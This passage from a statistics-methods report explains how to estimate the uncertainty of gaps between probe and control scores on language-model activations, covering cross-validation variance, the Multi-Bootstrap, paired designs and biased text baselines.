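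To check their method by simulation, Nadeau and Bengio drew 300 examples from a letter-recognition dataset of 20,000 and repeated this 500 times. Each time, they tested hypotheses about the error rates of two classifiers, using 15 splits and a significance threshold of 0.10. The uncorrected test rejected true null hypotheses far more often than 10 per cent of the time, while the corrected test stayed at or close to 10 per cent. Using more than 15 splits barely improved the corrected test's ability to detect real differences.

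The formula is easy to misapply. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) multiplies the ordinary standard error by √(1 + n_test/n_train) and calls this the Nadeau–Bengio correction. The ordinary standard error already contains 1/√J, so the multiplier should be √(1 + J × n_test/n_train). With ten splits and a quarter of the data used for testing, the study multiplied by 1.15 instead of 2.08, so its intervals are a little over half as wide as they should be.

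Even the correct formula uses an approximation of ρ that can be too high or too low. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) examines a family of tests that divide the data into folds. In one case with many covariates, the correction overstates the variance for three or more folds, whereas the uncorrected formula understates it whenever the correlation is positive. Overstating the variance makes real effects harder to detect, but this is a safer error than finding effects that don't exist. The paper also warns that a better variance estimate is not enough if the average is far from normally distributed.

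### Why one cross-validation is not enough

In k-fold cross-validation, each item is in the test set exactly once, so the test sets don't overlap. But the training sets do, and with five folds, any two of them share three quarters of their items. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula based on a single run gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of the cross-validation estimate for every possible distribution of the data.

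The difficulty comes from the way the errors depend on one another. *Estimating the standard error of cross-Validation-Based estimators of classifier performance* (2019) explains that, by symmetry, only three quantities matter: the variance σ² of the error on one item, the covariance ω between two errors in the same fold, and the covariance γ between two errors in different folds. With n items and m items per fold, the variance of the overall error rate is

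(σ² + (m − 1)ω + (n − m)γ)/n.

A single run gives the squares and products of the observed errors, which have expected values of σ² + μ², ω + μ² and γ + μ², where μ is the true error rate. The formula weights these by 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n. Because the weights add up to 1, the expected value of the weighted sum is the correct variance plus μ². Subtracting the square of the observed error rate does not fix this, because the expected value of that square exceeds μ² by exactly the variance the researcher is trying to estimate.

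Researchers usually estimate the variance of the mean score by dividing the variance between the k fold scores by k. On average, this estimate is too low by γ. The theorem does not rule out useful estimates that are slightly biased, so researchers often apply the Nadeau–Bengio correction to cross-validation.

More data can remove the obstacle. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) points out that the theorem applies to a single run, and that the variance can be estimated from two or more independent repeats of the whole procedure. For a claim about new data, the repeats are independent only if each uses different items. Reshuffling the same 5,000 items into new folds shows how much the result depends on the folds, but every repeat still shares whatever is unusual about those items.

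Nadeau and Bengio's second method gets two independent results from one dataset by splitting it in half at random and running the full procedure on each half. Half the squared difference between the two results is an unbiased estimate of the variance for a dataset of half the size. Averaging over about ten random splits makes the estimate more stable. The estimate should be somewhat too large for the full dataset, because results from less data usually vary more. The method requires about ten times as much computation as the correction.

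### Would a second network give the same gap?

New splits, probe seeds and label shuffles all leave the trained network unchanged, and new random networks show only how much untrained networks vary. The earlier test on the locations of places, for example, had 100 randomised copies of Pythia-160m but only one trained copy, so it could not show how much the gap would change if someone trained Pythia-160m again from other starting weights.

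Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, made it possible to study the effect of random seeds for BERT by training 25 copies with the same architecture and training data but different starting weights and data order. Training each copy took about 1,728 hours of processor time on Google's TPU chips, which explains why most studies use a single copy.

In an experiment that resembles a probing study, they trained a small two-layer network on BERT's frozen activations to decide which person a pronoun refers to. They measured gender bias as the correlation, across occupations, between the network's errors or preferences and the share of women. They trained five such classifiers on each copy of BERT. Accuracy hardly differed between copies, at 62.6 per cent with a variation of 1.2 points, but the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Some of that range came from training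 the classifier, but much came from BERT's own seed, so a researcher with only one copy could have reported either weak or strong bias.

Sellam and colleagues also introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, which accounts for variation between networks and between test items at the same time. For 25 networks, it works as follows.

1. Record every network's result on every test item.
2. Draw 25 networks from the 25 with replacement, so that some occur more than once and others not at all.
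3. Draw a new test set of the original size in the same way, and use it for all the networks drawn.
4. Compute the average score over these networks and items.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 1,000. The spread of the averages estimates the uncertainty of the original average.

The shared test set in step 3 is important because some items may be hard for all 25 networks. Resampling each prediction separately would wrongly treat the 25 errors on such an item as independent evidence. When each network has several probe seeds, the method averages over those seeds within each drawn network.

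Sellam and colleagues used the method to compare two ways of reducing the bias. One continued BERT's training on sentences with swapped pronouns, and the other used such sentences from the beginning. The average bias correlations were 0.256 and 0.192. They computed the p-value for this difference in three ways:

| What the bootstrap resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Networks only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
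| Networks and occupations | 0.132 |

Resampling only the networks gave strong evidence that new copies of BERT would probably differ in the same direction on these 60 occupations, but it did not test whether the difference would also appear with other occupations. When both the networks and the occupations could vary, the evidence for a difference was weak.

For a probe, the researcher would compute the real score and the average control score on each network, then resample the networks and test items together. The claim that "BERT encodes parts of speech in its middle layers" requires several networks because it is about every network trained in the same way, and researchers can't estimate how much such networks differ from one copy. A claim about one particular model doesn't require several networks. For example, someone monitoring a deployed model with a probe only has to know how the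 probe performs on that model.

### Sharing splits and seeds between real and control runs

The real result R and the control result C can vary together, and the variance of the gap depends on how much they do:

Var(R − C) = Var(R) + Var(C) − 2Cov(R, C).

Suppose the real score and the control average each have a standard deviation of 0.020 across splits. If the researcher uses different splits for the two, the scores are roughly independent and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.028. If both use the same splits and their correlation is 0.5, the standard deviation falls to 0.020 and the variance is halved. The estimated standard error reflects this reduction only if the researcher subtracts the scores split by split and computes S² from the differences, rather than combining separate standard errors as if the scores were independent.

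How much sharing splits reduces the noise in the gap depends on the control. A network with random weights keeps the true labels, so an ambiguous sentence is likely to be hard for both probes, and their scores should rise and fall together. Hewitt and Liang's control task is linked to the real task in another way, since both get harder when many words in the test set are missing from the training data. If the control shuffles labels across items, an item that is easy under its true label is no easier under an arbitrary one, so sharing splits reduces the noise very little, though it takes no extra work.

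Between Hewitt and Liang's two tables, the bilinear probe's accuracy rose from 89.0 to 89.7 and its control accuracy rose from 82.4 to 83.0, so the gap changed by only 0.1. For the probe with one hidden layer, real accuracy rose by 0.2 and control accuracy by 0.5, so the gap moved from −0.7 to −1.0. The paper does not report whether the real and control runs shared seeds, and two cases are too few to estimate the correlation between real and control accuracy.

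Sharing the pretraining seed often helps more. In another comparison, Sellam and colleagues measured each copy of BERT before and after extra training on sentences with swapped pronouns. The bias correlations overlapped, ranging from 0.1 to 0.7 before and from 0.0 to 0.4 after. But most copies improved, and they estimated an average reduction of 0.162 (p = 0.001) with the paired Multi-Bootstrap. A control with random labels allows the same pairing, because the real and control probes can use the same trained network. For a control with random weights, the natural choice is the trained network's own starting weights, if they were saved.

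When the two sets of networks can't be paired, the Multi-Bootstrap draws them separately and treats their errors as uncorrelated. This overstates the uncertainty if the errors are positively correlated. It would understate the uncertainty if they were negatively correlated, but Sellam and colleagues consider that unlikely.

Using the same starting weights for the real and control probes matters less. Weights that suit one set of labels may not suit another, so there is little reason to expect the real and control scores to rise and fall together.

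Researchers should set separate seeds for the split, the probe and the control's randomisation. A real run and its controls can then share the split and probe seeds, while each control draw gets its own randomisation seed. If one seed sets all three, reshuffling the labels also changes the split and the probe's starting weights, and the researcher cannot tell which change moved the gap.

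## How do you put a confidence interval on the gap?

The permutation test ranked the invented probe's score among its 99 controls and gave p = 0.06. A researcher who reports the gap of 0.040 also needs a confidence interval to show which gap sizes are compatible with the data, because the p-value does not show this. The interval's width depends on which sources of error the researcher includes: the test items, the control draws, and the training runs and splits that produced the probe.

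### Three ranges that are easy to confuse

| Range | 95 per cent limits | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the controls | 0.471 to 0.569 | Where a single new control draw would usually score |
| Interval for the real score | 0.529 to 0.591 | Uncertainty about the trained probe's accuracy on new items |
| Interval for the gap | 0.009 to 0.071 | Uncertainty about how far that accuracy lies above the controls' average |

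The control scores average 0.520 with a standard deviation of 0.025, so the range within 1.96 standard deviations of the average runs from 0.471 to 0.569, which includes the real score of 0.560. More control draws would locate this range more precisely but would not make it narrower. They would reduce the standard error of the controls' average, which is 0.025/√99, or 0.0025, with the current 99 draws. An error bar showing the standard deviation is about ten times as long as one showing the standard error, so a chart has to be labeled with the one it uses.

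### Why overlap does not settle the question

Readers often compare two scores by checking whether their intervals overlap. For two independent estimates with standard errors SE_A and SE_B, the 95 per cent intervals overlap if the estimates are less than 1.96(SE_A + SE_B) apart. But the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is smaller than SE_A + SE_B, so the difference can be significant at the 0.05 level even when the intervals overlap. If the two standard errors are equal, the intervals overlap up to a difference of 3.92 standard errors, but a difference of 2.77 is already significant.

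Two confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between their estimates is significant. Greenland and colleagues give the example of estimates of 3 and 12, with intervals from 1.04 to 4.96 and from 4.16 to 19.84. The difference of 9 has a standard error of 4.1, and p is 0.03. Intervals that don't overlap do imply a significant difference, because the standard error of a difference can't exceed the sum of the two standard errors. Greenland and colleagues add that a difference is not significant if one interval contains the other estimate. This rule can fail when both scores come from the same test items, because the difference may then have a smaller standard error than either score.

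*Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compares two versions of a model on 1,000 questions from MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images. The versions scored 81.0 and 76.7 per cent. Separate intervals for these accuracies run from 78.6 to 83.4 and from 74.1 to 79.3, so they overlap. But both versions were right on 727 questions and wrong on 150, and those 877 questions contribute nothing to the difference. It comes entirely from the c = 83 questions that only the better version got right and the b = 40 that only the other did. With δ = (c − b)/n = 0.043,

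standard error = √(((b + c)/n − δ²)/(n − 1)) = 0.011,

and the interval for the difference runs from 2.1 to 6.5 points. Treating the two scores as independent would have given 0.7 to 7.9. The same formula works for a probe and a single control draw that keeps the true labels, such as a network with random weights, as long as the items are independent and the claim concerns only those two trained probes.

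### The variance of the gap

With several control draws, the researcher has to separate the errors that the draws share from the errors they don't. Let the score of control k be

C_k = μ + u + v_k.

Here μ is the score that controls would average over all datasets and all draws. The error u is common to every draw, because they all use the same items, and v_k belongs to draw k alone, with its own labelling or random network and its newly trained probe. Averaging K draws leaves u untouched and shrinks only the independent part:

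Var(C̄) = σ_u² + σ_v²/K.

The formula given earlier for the variance of a gap comes from squaring the error in the real score R minus the error in the control, and taking the expected value. With the control average C̄, it becomes

Var(R − C̄) = Var(R) + Var(C̄) − 2Cov(R, C̄).

If the v_k are unrelated to the error in the real score, the covariance comes only from u, so it doesn't depend on K either. Even with unlimited controls, the variance of the gap would still be Var(R) + σ_u² − 2Cov(R, u).

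The standard deviation of the control scores on one dataset estimates only σ_v. An unusually hard test set would lower all the control scores together, shifting their average but not their spread.

Miller considers a similar case, in which a language model answers each test question several times. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, averaging two answers per question reduces the variance of the average score by a third compared with one answer, and averaging four reduces it by half. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, because the remaining third of the variance comes from the choice of questions.

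Shared errors can also make the gap more precise, because they partly cancel. Suppose σ_u is 0.010 in the invented study and the real score has a standard error of 0.0157 from its test items. With 99 controls, the standard error of the gap is 0.019 if u is uncorrelated with the error in the real score, but 0.014 if their correlation is 0.5. Leaving out both the shared error and the covariance would give 0.016, which is too small in the first case and too large in the second.

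*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that averaging and pairing work best together on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical language models that each solve about half the problems, the standard error of the difference is 6 points if the analyst treats the scores as independent. Averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to 4, and so does pairing, which compares the models problem by problem. Doing both lowers it to between 1 and 2. Averaging removes the noise in individual answers, and pairing then cancels most of the remaining noise, which comes from some problems being harder than others for both models.

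### Three intervals for the invented probe

The simplest calculation for the invented probe assumes that the 1,000 test items are independent, that the control draws share no error (σ_u = 0), and that errors in the real score are unrelated to errors in the controls. It also assumes that any included errors from retraining and new splits are independent of test-item errors. Under these assumptions, the variances add.

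| Errors included | Standard error of the gap | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Test items (0.0157) and the average of 99 controls (0.0025) | 0.0159 | 0.040 ± 0.031, or 0.009 to 0.071 |
| The same, plus retraining and new splits (0.018) | 0.0240 | 0.040 ± 0.047, or −0.007 to 0.087 |
| The same, but with one control draw (0.025) instead of 99 | 0.0346 | 0.040 ± 0.068, or −0.028 to 0.108 |

The gap is 0.040 in every row, but only the narrowest of the three intervals excludes zero. With 99 controls and a fixed probe, the controls contribute only 2.5 per cent of the variance, so adding another 900 would barely change the interval. When there is only one control, it contributes more than half of the variance, even if it scores exactly 0.520.

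The figure of 0.018 is an assumption. In a real study, the researcher would estimate it by retraining the probe on several splits and correcting for the data the splits share.

All three intervals also assume that the errors are roughly normal. Wang considers this safe once a test has more than about 100 questions, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that such intervals are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred. A thousand independent items meet both thresholds. If the items were tokens from 25 reviews, with one label per review, the relevant number would be 25, which is below both.

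### Why the narrowest interval disagrees with the permutation test

With an interval from 0.009 to 0.071, the gap is 2.5 standard errors above zero, which corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.006. The permutation test gave a p-value of 0.06. The p-values differ because the two calculations divide the same gap by different amounts of noise, 0.0159 for the interval and 0.025 for the permutation test.

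Sampling 1,000 independent items would give the control scores a standard deviation of about 0.016. Their actual standard deviation is 0.025, so the new labellings and newly trained probes must add about 0.019. A formula based on individual items leaves out this added variation. Wang makes a similar point about training seeds. A seed can change a model's results on many questions at once, but the formula assumes that chance affects each question separately. If retraining the real probe adds a similar amount of noise, its score is about as variable as a control's. Adding the 0.018 to the interval then brings it close to the permutation test, with a one-sided p-value of 0.048.

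The narrow interval is still valid for the limited claim that this one trained probe would do better on new items than the average control, but the same claim could be made about many controls. A control trained on random labels that scored 0.560, while the others averaged 0.520, would also have a gap of 0.040 ± 0.031. With a standard deviation of 0.025 among controls, about 21 in 100 would fall far enough from the average for such an interval to exclude zero, whereas a researcher testing the null hypothesis would expect five.

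The choice between one-sided and two-sided tests accounts for another small discrepancy. A 95 per cent interval leaves 2.5 per cent on each side, so it can include zero even when a one-sided p-value is below 0.05. This happens with the interval that includes retraining error. At 90 per cent, that interval would run from 0.0005 to 0.0795 and just exclude zero, but the difference is not substantively important.

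An interval and a test can also disagree even when they account for the same sources of error. *The Organization of Inference* (2026), a study of AI workflows under limits on computation, reports an effect with a bootstrap interval from −0.158 to −0.008, which excludes zero, but a test that randomly reversed the sign of each task's difference gave p = 0.056. The bootstrap simulates repeats of the study centred on the observed effect, while the sign reversals simulate studies in which the true effect is zero, so the two methods can lead to different conclusions when a result is near the significance threshold.

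### A bootstrap for the gap

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for an ordinary average over many questions, because the formula gives the same answer with less work. The bootstrap becomes useful when the score or the sampling is complicated, as it is for a gap that depends on grouped items, several control draws and several training runs.

1. For every test item, save the predictions of the real probe and of each control probe, and note which group the item belongs to, such as its text or participant.
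2. Draw groups with replacement until there are as many as in the original data. Keep all the items in each drawn group, together with their real and control predictions.
3. If the claim covers new control draws, also draw K controls with replacement from the K available, and use the same ones for every item.
4. If the claim covers new training runs, draw from the available runs in the same way. If a real run and its controls share a split or a trained network, draw them together.
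5. Compute the real score on the drawn items and subtract the average control score.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 several thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the resulting gaps form the interval.

Drawing whole groups can make the interval much wider. *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* also tested its two models on DynaMath, which has 501 questions in ten variants each. The difference was 4.0 points, and drawing whole questions gave an interval from 2.1 to 5.9. The formula for independent items, applied to all 5,010 variants, would have given 3.2 to 4.8, less than half the width. Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error of a model's score on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

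What counts as a group depends on how the data were produced. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) keeps all the paraphrases of a question together. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether changing a model's activations reduces harmful actions, keeps related scenarios together with their translations and repeated responses. A single item can also form a group, as when a researcher repeats cross-validation with different folds, which gives each item several held-out predictions. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) advises including all of an item's predictions in a bootstrap sample or none of them, because an easy item tends to be easy in every repeat.

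Step 2 also preserves the pairing between real and control results. *Same Evidence, Different Target* compares systems on 49 pairs of test items by resampling the pairs 2,000 times, using the same sample for both systems each time. With separate samples, one system might get easier items than the other, which would widen the interval unnecessarily.

Step 3 assumes that the researcher used each control labelling with every trained network. If each network has its own controls, the controls are nested within the networks, and the researcher resamples only the networks, as in the Multi-Bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues. The differences between the networks' control averages already include the noise from drawing the controls, so resampling the controls too would count that noise twice.

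By the same logic, extra training seeds should not count as extra evidence. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares vision models with data from people. In one check on a dataset with eight participants, the study averaged over seeds within each participant and ran a t-test on the eight averages, so the sample size did not depend on the number of seeds.

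Resampling a few runs gives intervals that are too narrow. With three runs, one resample in 27 consists of the lowest run three times. Since 1/27 is more than 2.5 per cent, the lower limit of a 95 per cent interval for the average is the lowest score, and likewise the upper limit is the highest. If errors are symmetric, all three runs land on the same side of the true value a quarter of the time, so this nominal 95 per cent interval contains the true value in only 75 per cent of studies.

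*Commutator Memory* (2026) reports six comparisons of 30 trials each, with ten trials from each of three seeds. Resampling individual trials gave intervals that excluded zero in all six comparisons, but resampling whole seeds did so in only three. The paper treats its intervals as descriptions of variability, not as formal tests, which is sensible with three seeds.

### What a fixed probe leaves out

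Skipping steps 3 and 4 saves time because the researcher needs only the saved predictions from one real run. The interval then applies to these particular trained probes and leaves out the variation from new training items, splits, seeds and labellings.

Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, trained five language models on different kinds of mathematics problems, with three seeds each. To compute confidence intervals, they averaged the results for each test problem over the seeds and then resampled the problems. They explain that these intervals are conditional on the trained models, and they report each seed's result separately. In their main experiment, all 15 combinations of model and seed favoured the same kind of training problem. This is good evidence that the direction of the effect doesn't depend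 on one lucky run, but the intervals would be wider if they included variation between seeds.

For the interval to reflect the choice of training data, the researcher has to retrain the probes on resampled data. If the researcher draws a new dataset with replacement and then runs cross-validation on it, copies of one item can land in both the training and the test part. With five folds, a test item has a copy in the training part with probability 1 − e^(−0.8), or about 55 per cent.

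Subtracting the control does not remove this leak. A probe that memorises its training items perfectly gets the 55 per cent of test items with copies in the training set right, whether the labels are real or random, as long as all copies of an item have the same label. The real and control scores can then differ only on the other 45 per cent. In the invented example, the real score would rise from 0.560 to about 0.80 and the control from 0.520 to about 0.78, so the gap would shrink from 0.040 to 0.018.

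Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate*, simulated a linear regression on ten variables with 90 observations. Resampling before cross-validation made the estimated prediction error too low by 0.80 of its standard deviation. To keep all copies of an item on the same side of the split, they split the original data first and then weight each item by the number of times the bootstrap drew it. For probes, the researcher would split whole groups and use the same weights and splits for the real run and its controls.

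A bootstrap training set contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct items it was drawn from, which tends to make the trained model worse. Cai and colleagues partly compensate by moving more of the data into the training part, but compensating fully would make the test part too small.

The remaining obstacle is computation. A bootstrap with 400 resamples and 200 random splits in each would require training 80,000 models. Cai and colleagues use 10 to 20 splits per resample instead. With so few, the average for each resample still contains noise from the choice of splits, so they estimate that noise from the differences between splits and subtract it:

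variance from the data = variance between resample averages − (variance between splits)/(number of splits).

With 20 splits, this takes 8,000 models. Adding 99 controls to every resample would multiply the work again, though for ridge probes the extra labellings take little compute because of the label-free matrix described earlier.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) avoids duplicates in another way. It draws the training set with replacement and takes the test items only from the data that the draw missed, about 37 per cent of the total.

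Confidence intervals computed by retraining the probe describe the average performance of the training procedure. In the simulation by Cai and colleagues, the cross-validated error on each dataset was almost unrelated to the true error of the model trained on it, although the two had nearly the same average. A researcher who plans to use one probe therefore learns more by testing that probe, without retraining it, on a large set of new items.

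### Comparing two gaps

Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers was a comparison of two gaps. To judge whether the layers differ, a researcher needs an interval for the difference of differences,

D = (R₂ − C₂) − (R₁ − C₁) = (R₂ − R₁) − (C₂ − C₁),

where the subscripts are the layers. For the linear probe on ELMo, D is 31.4 − 26.0, or 5.4 points.

Testing each gap against zero can't replace this interval. Greenland and colleagues describe two trials that both find an effect of 3, with standard errors of 2 and 1. The p-values are 0.13 and 0.003, so only one result is significant. In the same way, one layer's gap can be significant and another's insignificant even when the two gaps are equal.

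Both layers should have the same control labellings, because some random labellings are easier to learn than others, for instance when several very frequent words happen to draw the same tag. This variation in difficulty would enter D if each layer had its own labelling, but much of it cancels in C₂ − C₁ when the layers share labellings. For controls with random weights, the researcher can read both layers from the same random networks.

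Each shared labelling gives a value of D, and the spread of these values shows how much D depends on the labelling. Dividing their standard deviation by √K gives an incomplete standard error because R₂ − R₁ is the same in all of them. The bootstrap includes the missing errors if each repetition uses the same draw of groups, labellings and training runs for both layers.

Suppose the invented probe has a gap of 0.070 at another layer, so that D, the difference between the two gaps, is 0.030, and each gap has a standard error of 0.024. If the errors at the two layers were independent, the interval for D would be 0.030 ± 0.067. If shared items, splits and labellings give the errors a correlation of 0.7, the interval narrows to 0.030 ± 0.036. This still includes zero, and the correlation would have to be about 0.80 for the interval to exclude it. Even with a careful design, D can remain uncertain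 because it contains the errors of four scores.

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) put a confidence interval on a difference of this kind in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*. They changed a model's activations to represent a different fact about a small network of points and measured the effect on the model's answer. They then subtracted the average effect of two scrambled versions of the change, which served as controls. They did this for a task where the fact mattered and a task where it was irrelevant, and subtracted the second adjusted effect from the first. To get the interval, they resampled whole groups of prompts that used the same names 10,000 times, keeping the two tasks paired. They did not resample the scrambled versions, so the interval doesn't fully reflect how much the result depends on which two were used.

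*The Organization of Inference* shows why the difference needs its own interval. The interval for the effect of planning was −0.304 to −0.154 with a 12,000-token limit and −0.158 to −0.008 with a 24,000-token limit. The interval for the difference between the two effects, computed task by task, is 0.042 to 0.258, which excludes zero even though the two separate intervals overlap slightly. A reader who relied on that overlap would conclude that the limit might make no difference.

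## When does the baseline itself produce a false result?

So far, this report has treated the control's average as a fair reference point with some noise around it. This is reasonable for shuffled labels, because the control probe has the same activations, number of items and settings as the real one. Many studies instead compare a probe with a text baseline, a classifier that predicts the same labels from features of the text, such as word counts, without any activations. For example, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the probe's accuracy at its best layer minus that of the strongest text baseline. A text baseline has different inputs from the probe, so a gap can arise merely because those inputs are harder to learn from. The baseline's accuracy is also an estimate, so any error in it becomes an error in the gap.

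Florian Braun measured both problems in *Excess Separability*, which uses a probe on a model's activations to look for signs that the model was trained on a benchmark's questions. The probe separates suspect questions from unseen reference questions, and Braun subtracts what a text baseline can predict.

Braun first ran the procedure on simulated activations. The two sets differed as texts but contained no trace of training, so every result significant at the 0.05 threshold was a false positive. Each simulated dataset had 12 layers, 96 activations per item, 200 suspect items and 400 reference items. Sim-A generates each layer independently, while Sim-B adds each layer's output to the previous one, as a transformer does.

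### Too many features in the baseline

The obvious statistic is the probe's balanced accuracy minus the baseline's, at the layer where this difference is largest. Its false positive rate was 0.030 when the baseline had 96 features, as many as the activations, but 0.530 with 400 features and 0.988 with 1,200. As features were added, the baseline's score fell from 0.652 to 0.609 and then to 0.570.

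A classifier estimates a weight for every feature, and with only a few hundred items, more weights mean more estimation error. The 1,200 features could in principle separate the two sets as well as the 96, but the classifier fitted to them was further from the best weights. That alone widened the gap by about 0.08. A permutation test cannot correct for this, because shuffling the labels reduces both classifiers to guessing. The shuffled gaps therefore centre on zero however many features the baseline has, while the real gap includes the baseline's shortfall.

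Suppose the 0.520 in the invented example were the score of a text baseline with thousands of features, and a smaller selection of them would have scored 0.550. Three quarters of the 0.040 gap would then come from the choice of features. Baselines with thousands of features are common. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), for example, uses 10,000 word and word-pair features. On real text, the additional features may also carry information, so a larger baseline can be stronger or weaker, and researchers have to try several sizes to find out which.

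To avoid a false negative, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed comparing two classifiers with inputs of the same length. One receives the baseline features joined to the activations, and the other receives the baseline features joined to zeros. If activations carried only the part-of-speech information that a word's identity leaves open, they would score below a baseline given the word's identity, and subtracting the scores would give a negative result even though the activations add information. With the new comparison, the first layer's advantage over the second in ELMo shrank from 0.04 to 0.02 bits for coarse parts of speech.

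The estimation problem remains even when the inputs have equal length. Weights on zeros never affect a prediction, so only the classifier with real activations has additional noise, and the gap tends to be too small. Hewitt and colleagues could ignore this because their theory concerns the best possible probe of a given type, not one fitted to limited data. With limited data, a researcher could replace the zeros with activations shuffled between items, which would add the same number of noisy features to both classifiers.

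### Assuming that the baseline is flat

Braun next tried a statistic in which the baseline's size cancels out. It is a weighted sum of the probe's accuracies, with one weight per layer and weights that add up to zero. With weights of −1, 0 and 1 and accuracies of 0.60, 0.63 and 0.66, the sum is 0.06. Subtracting 0.57 or 0.65 from all three accuracies leaves the sum at 0.06. The false positive rate was 0.025 or lower at all three sizes.

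This statistic measures whether the two sets become easier to separate in later layers. An increase is evidence about the training data only if surface differences are equally easy to read at every layer. When Braun made these differences grow with depth by 25 per cent in Sim-A, the false positive rate rose from 0.017 to 0.283, and with 50 per cent growth it reached 0.717. In Sim-B the surface signal faded with depth. Accuracy fell from 0.754 at the embeddings to 0.657 at the last layer, which pushed the statistic below zero. The test gave no false positives in Sim-B, but it also could not detect real effects.

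The remedy is to estimate the pattern across layers. Braun splits part of the reference set into two groups that differ in some surface feature, called the key. The model has seen neither group, so any separation between them comes from the text. A probe learns to tell the groups apart at each layer, and its accuracy becomes a "placebo" baseline:

T = Σ w_ℓ (A_ℓ − A_ℓ^placebo),

where A_ℓ is the real probe's accuracy at layer ℓ and w_ℓ is that layer's weight. A search over possible splits picks the one whose separation at the embeddings is closest to that of the real comparison. With this correction, false positive rates ranged from 0.033 to 0.083 in six conditions. Those rates fit 23 false positives in 360 runs, or 0.064, which is compatible with 0.05.

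The correction depends on the quality of the key. Braun found that a poor key lowered the test's power from 0.825 to 0.450 while the false positive rate stayed at or below 0.050, and called this failure benign. But Braun checked this only in Sim-B, where the uncorrected test failed to detect the effect. A useless key produces two groups that hardly differ, so the placebo is nearly flat and the test reverts to its uncorrected form. In Sim-A, the uncorrected test had a false positive rate of up to 0.717, so a poor key would probably cause false positives there too.

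### Sample size and tuning

Fitting the placebo on half as many items as the real probe gave a false positive rate of 0.217 in Sim-A, compared with 0.067 when the sizes matched. Accuracy rises with the number of training items, by different amounts at different layers, so a smaller baseline has lower accuracy and a different profile across layers. In Sim-B the smaller size made no difference. The protocol now requires twice as many reference items as suspect items, with half of the reference items used for the comparison and half for the placebo.

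Real text baselines also depend heavily on the number of labels. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a text classifier for toxicity had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,082. If a probe were trained on all the labels and its baseline on only 500, the probe's advantage would be overstated by 0.068.

The mismatch can also understate the probe's advantage over the baseline. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) used probes to recognise ten emotions from a language model's activations. The main probe's accuracy was 63.6 per cent with 320 training examples per emotion and 58.7 per cent with 80. A text baseline trained on the full training set scored 54.6 per cent, so the gap is 9.0 points when the probe has 320 examples per emotion but would be only 4.1 points with 80.

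If a researcher searches over settings for the probe but leaves the baseline at its defaults, the gap includes the benefit of the search. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) comes close to a matched design. Its text baseline uses the probe's eight folds and the same kind of logistic regression, and the baseline in its charts is the best of four sets of text features. But it fixes the baseline's penalty on large weights at a single value. Word counts and activations have different scales, so a penalty that suits activations may be much too strong or too weak for word counts, and giving both classifiers the same penalty doesn't guarantee that they are equally well tuned. *From Encoding to Generation* used cross-validation to choose settings for the baselines that had any.

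### How certain are the simulated error rates?

A false positive rate from a simulation is an estimate, and its standard error has the same formula as that of an accuracy, with simulation runs in place of test items. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* reviewed 100 simulation studies from a medical statistics journal, and 93 of them did not mention this standard error. *Excess Separability* does not give it either. The paper reports 40 to 60 runs per condition, but no number of runs in that range can produce a rate of 0.030 or 0.988. Those rates are consistent with 3 of 100 runs and 79 of 80, so the counts below are inferred from the published rates.

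| Comparison | Rate with the flawed choice | Standard error | Rate with the better choice | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 baseline features or 96 | 0.988 (79 of 80) | 0.012 | 0.030 (3 of 100) | 0.017 |
| Flat or estimated baseline | 0.717 (43 of 60) | 0.058 | 0.050 (3 of 60) | 0.028 |
| Half-size or full-size baseline | 0.217 (13 of 60) | 0.053 | 0.067 (4 of 60) | 0.032 |
| Item bootstrap or refitted permutation | 0.087 (7 of 80) | 0.032 | 0.025 (2 of 80) | 0.017 |

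The effects of too many features and of a flat baseline are far larger than sampling error. The effect of the half-size baseline, a difference of 0.150, is less certain. If the two sets of runs were independent, its 95 per cent interval is about 0.03 to 0.27, so the paper's statement that the smaller baseline triples the error rate is only a rough estimate.

The evidence that the item bootstrap, which resamples items but keeps the trained probe, gives too many false positives is weak. A test with a true error rate of exactly 0.05 would give seven or more false positives in 80 runs about one time in ten. The interval for the difference in error rate between the bootstrap and the permutation test, −0.01 to 0.13, includes zero. A paired comparison would be more precise if both methods analysed the same simulated datasets, but even if the bootstrap rejected in the same two runs as the permutation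 test and in five others, the paired p-value would be 0.06. Keeping the probe fixed is still a good reason to expect too many false positives, but these runs are too few to estimate precisely how many.

Estimating a rate near 0.05 with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 1,900 runs. Braun's whole simulation study takes about ten minutes on four processor cores, so it would take roughly five hours with 1,900 runs.

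### When the baseline is noisier than the null distribution

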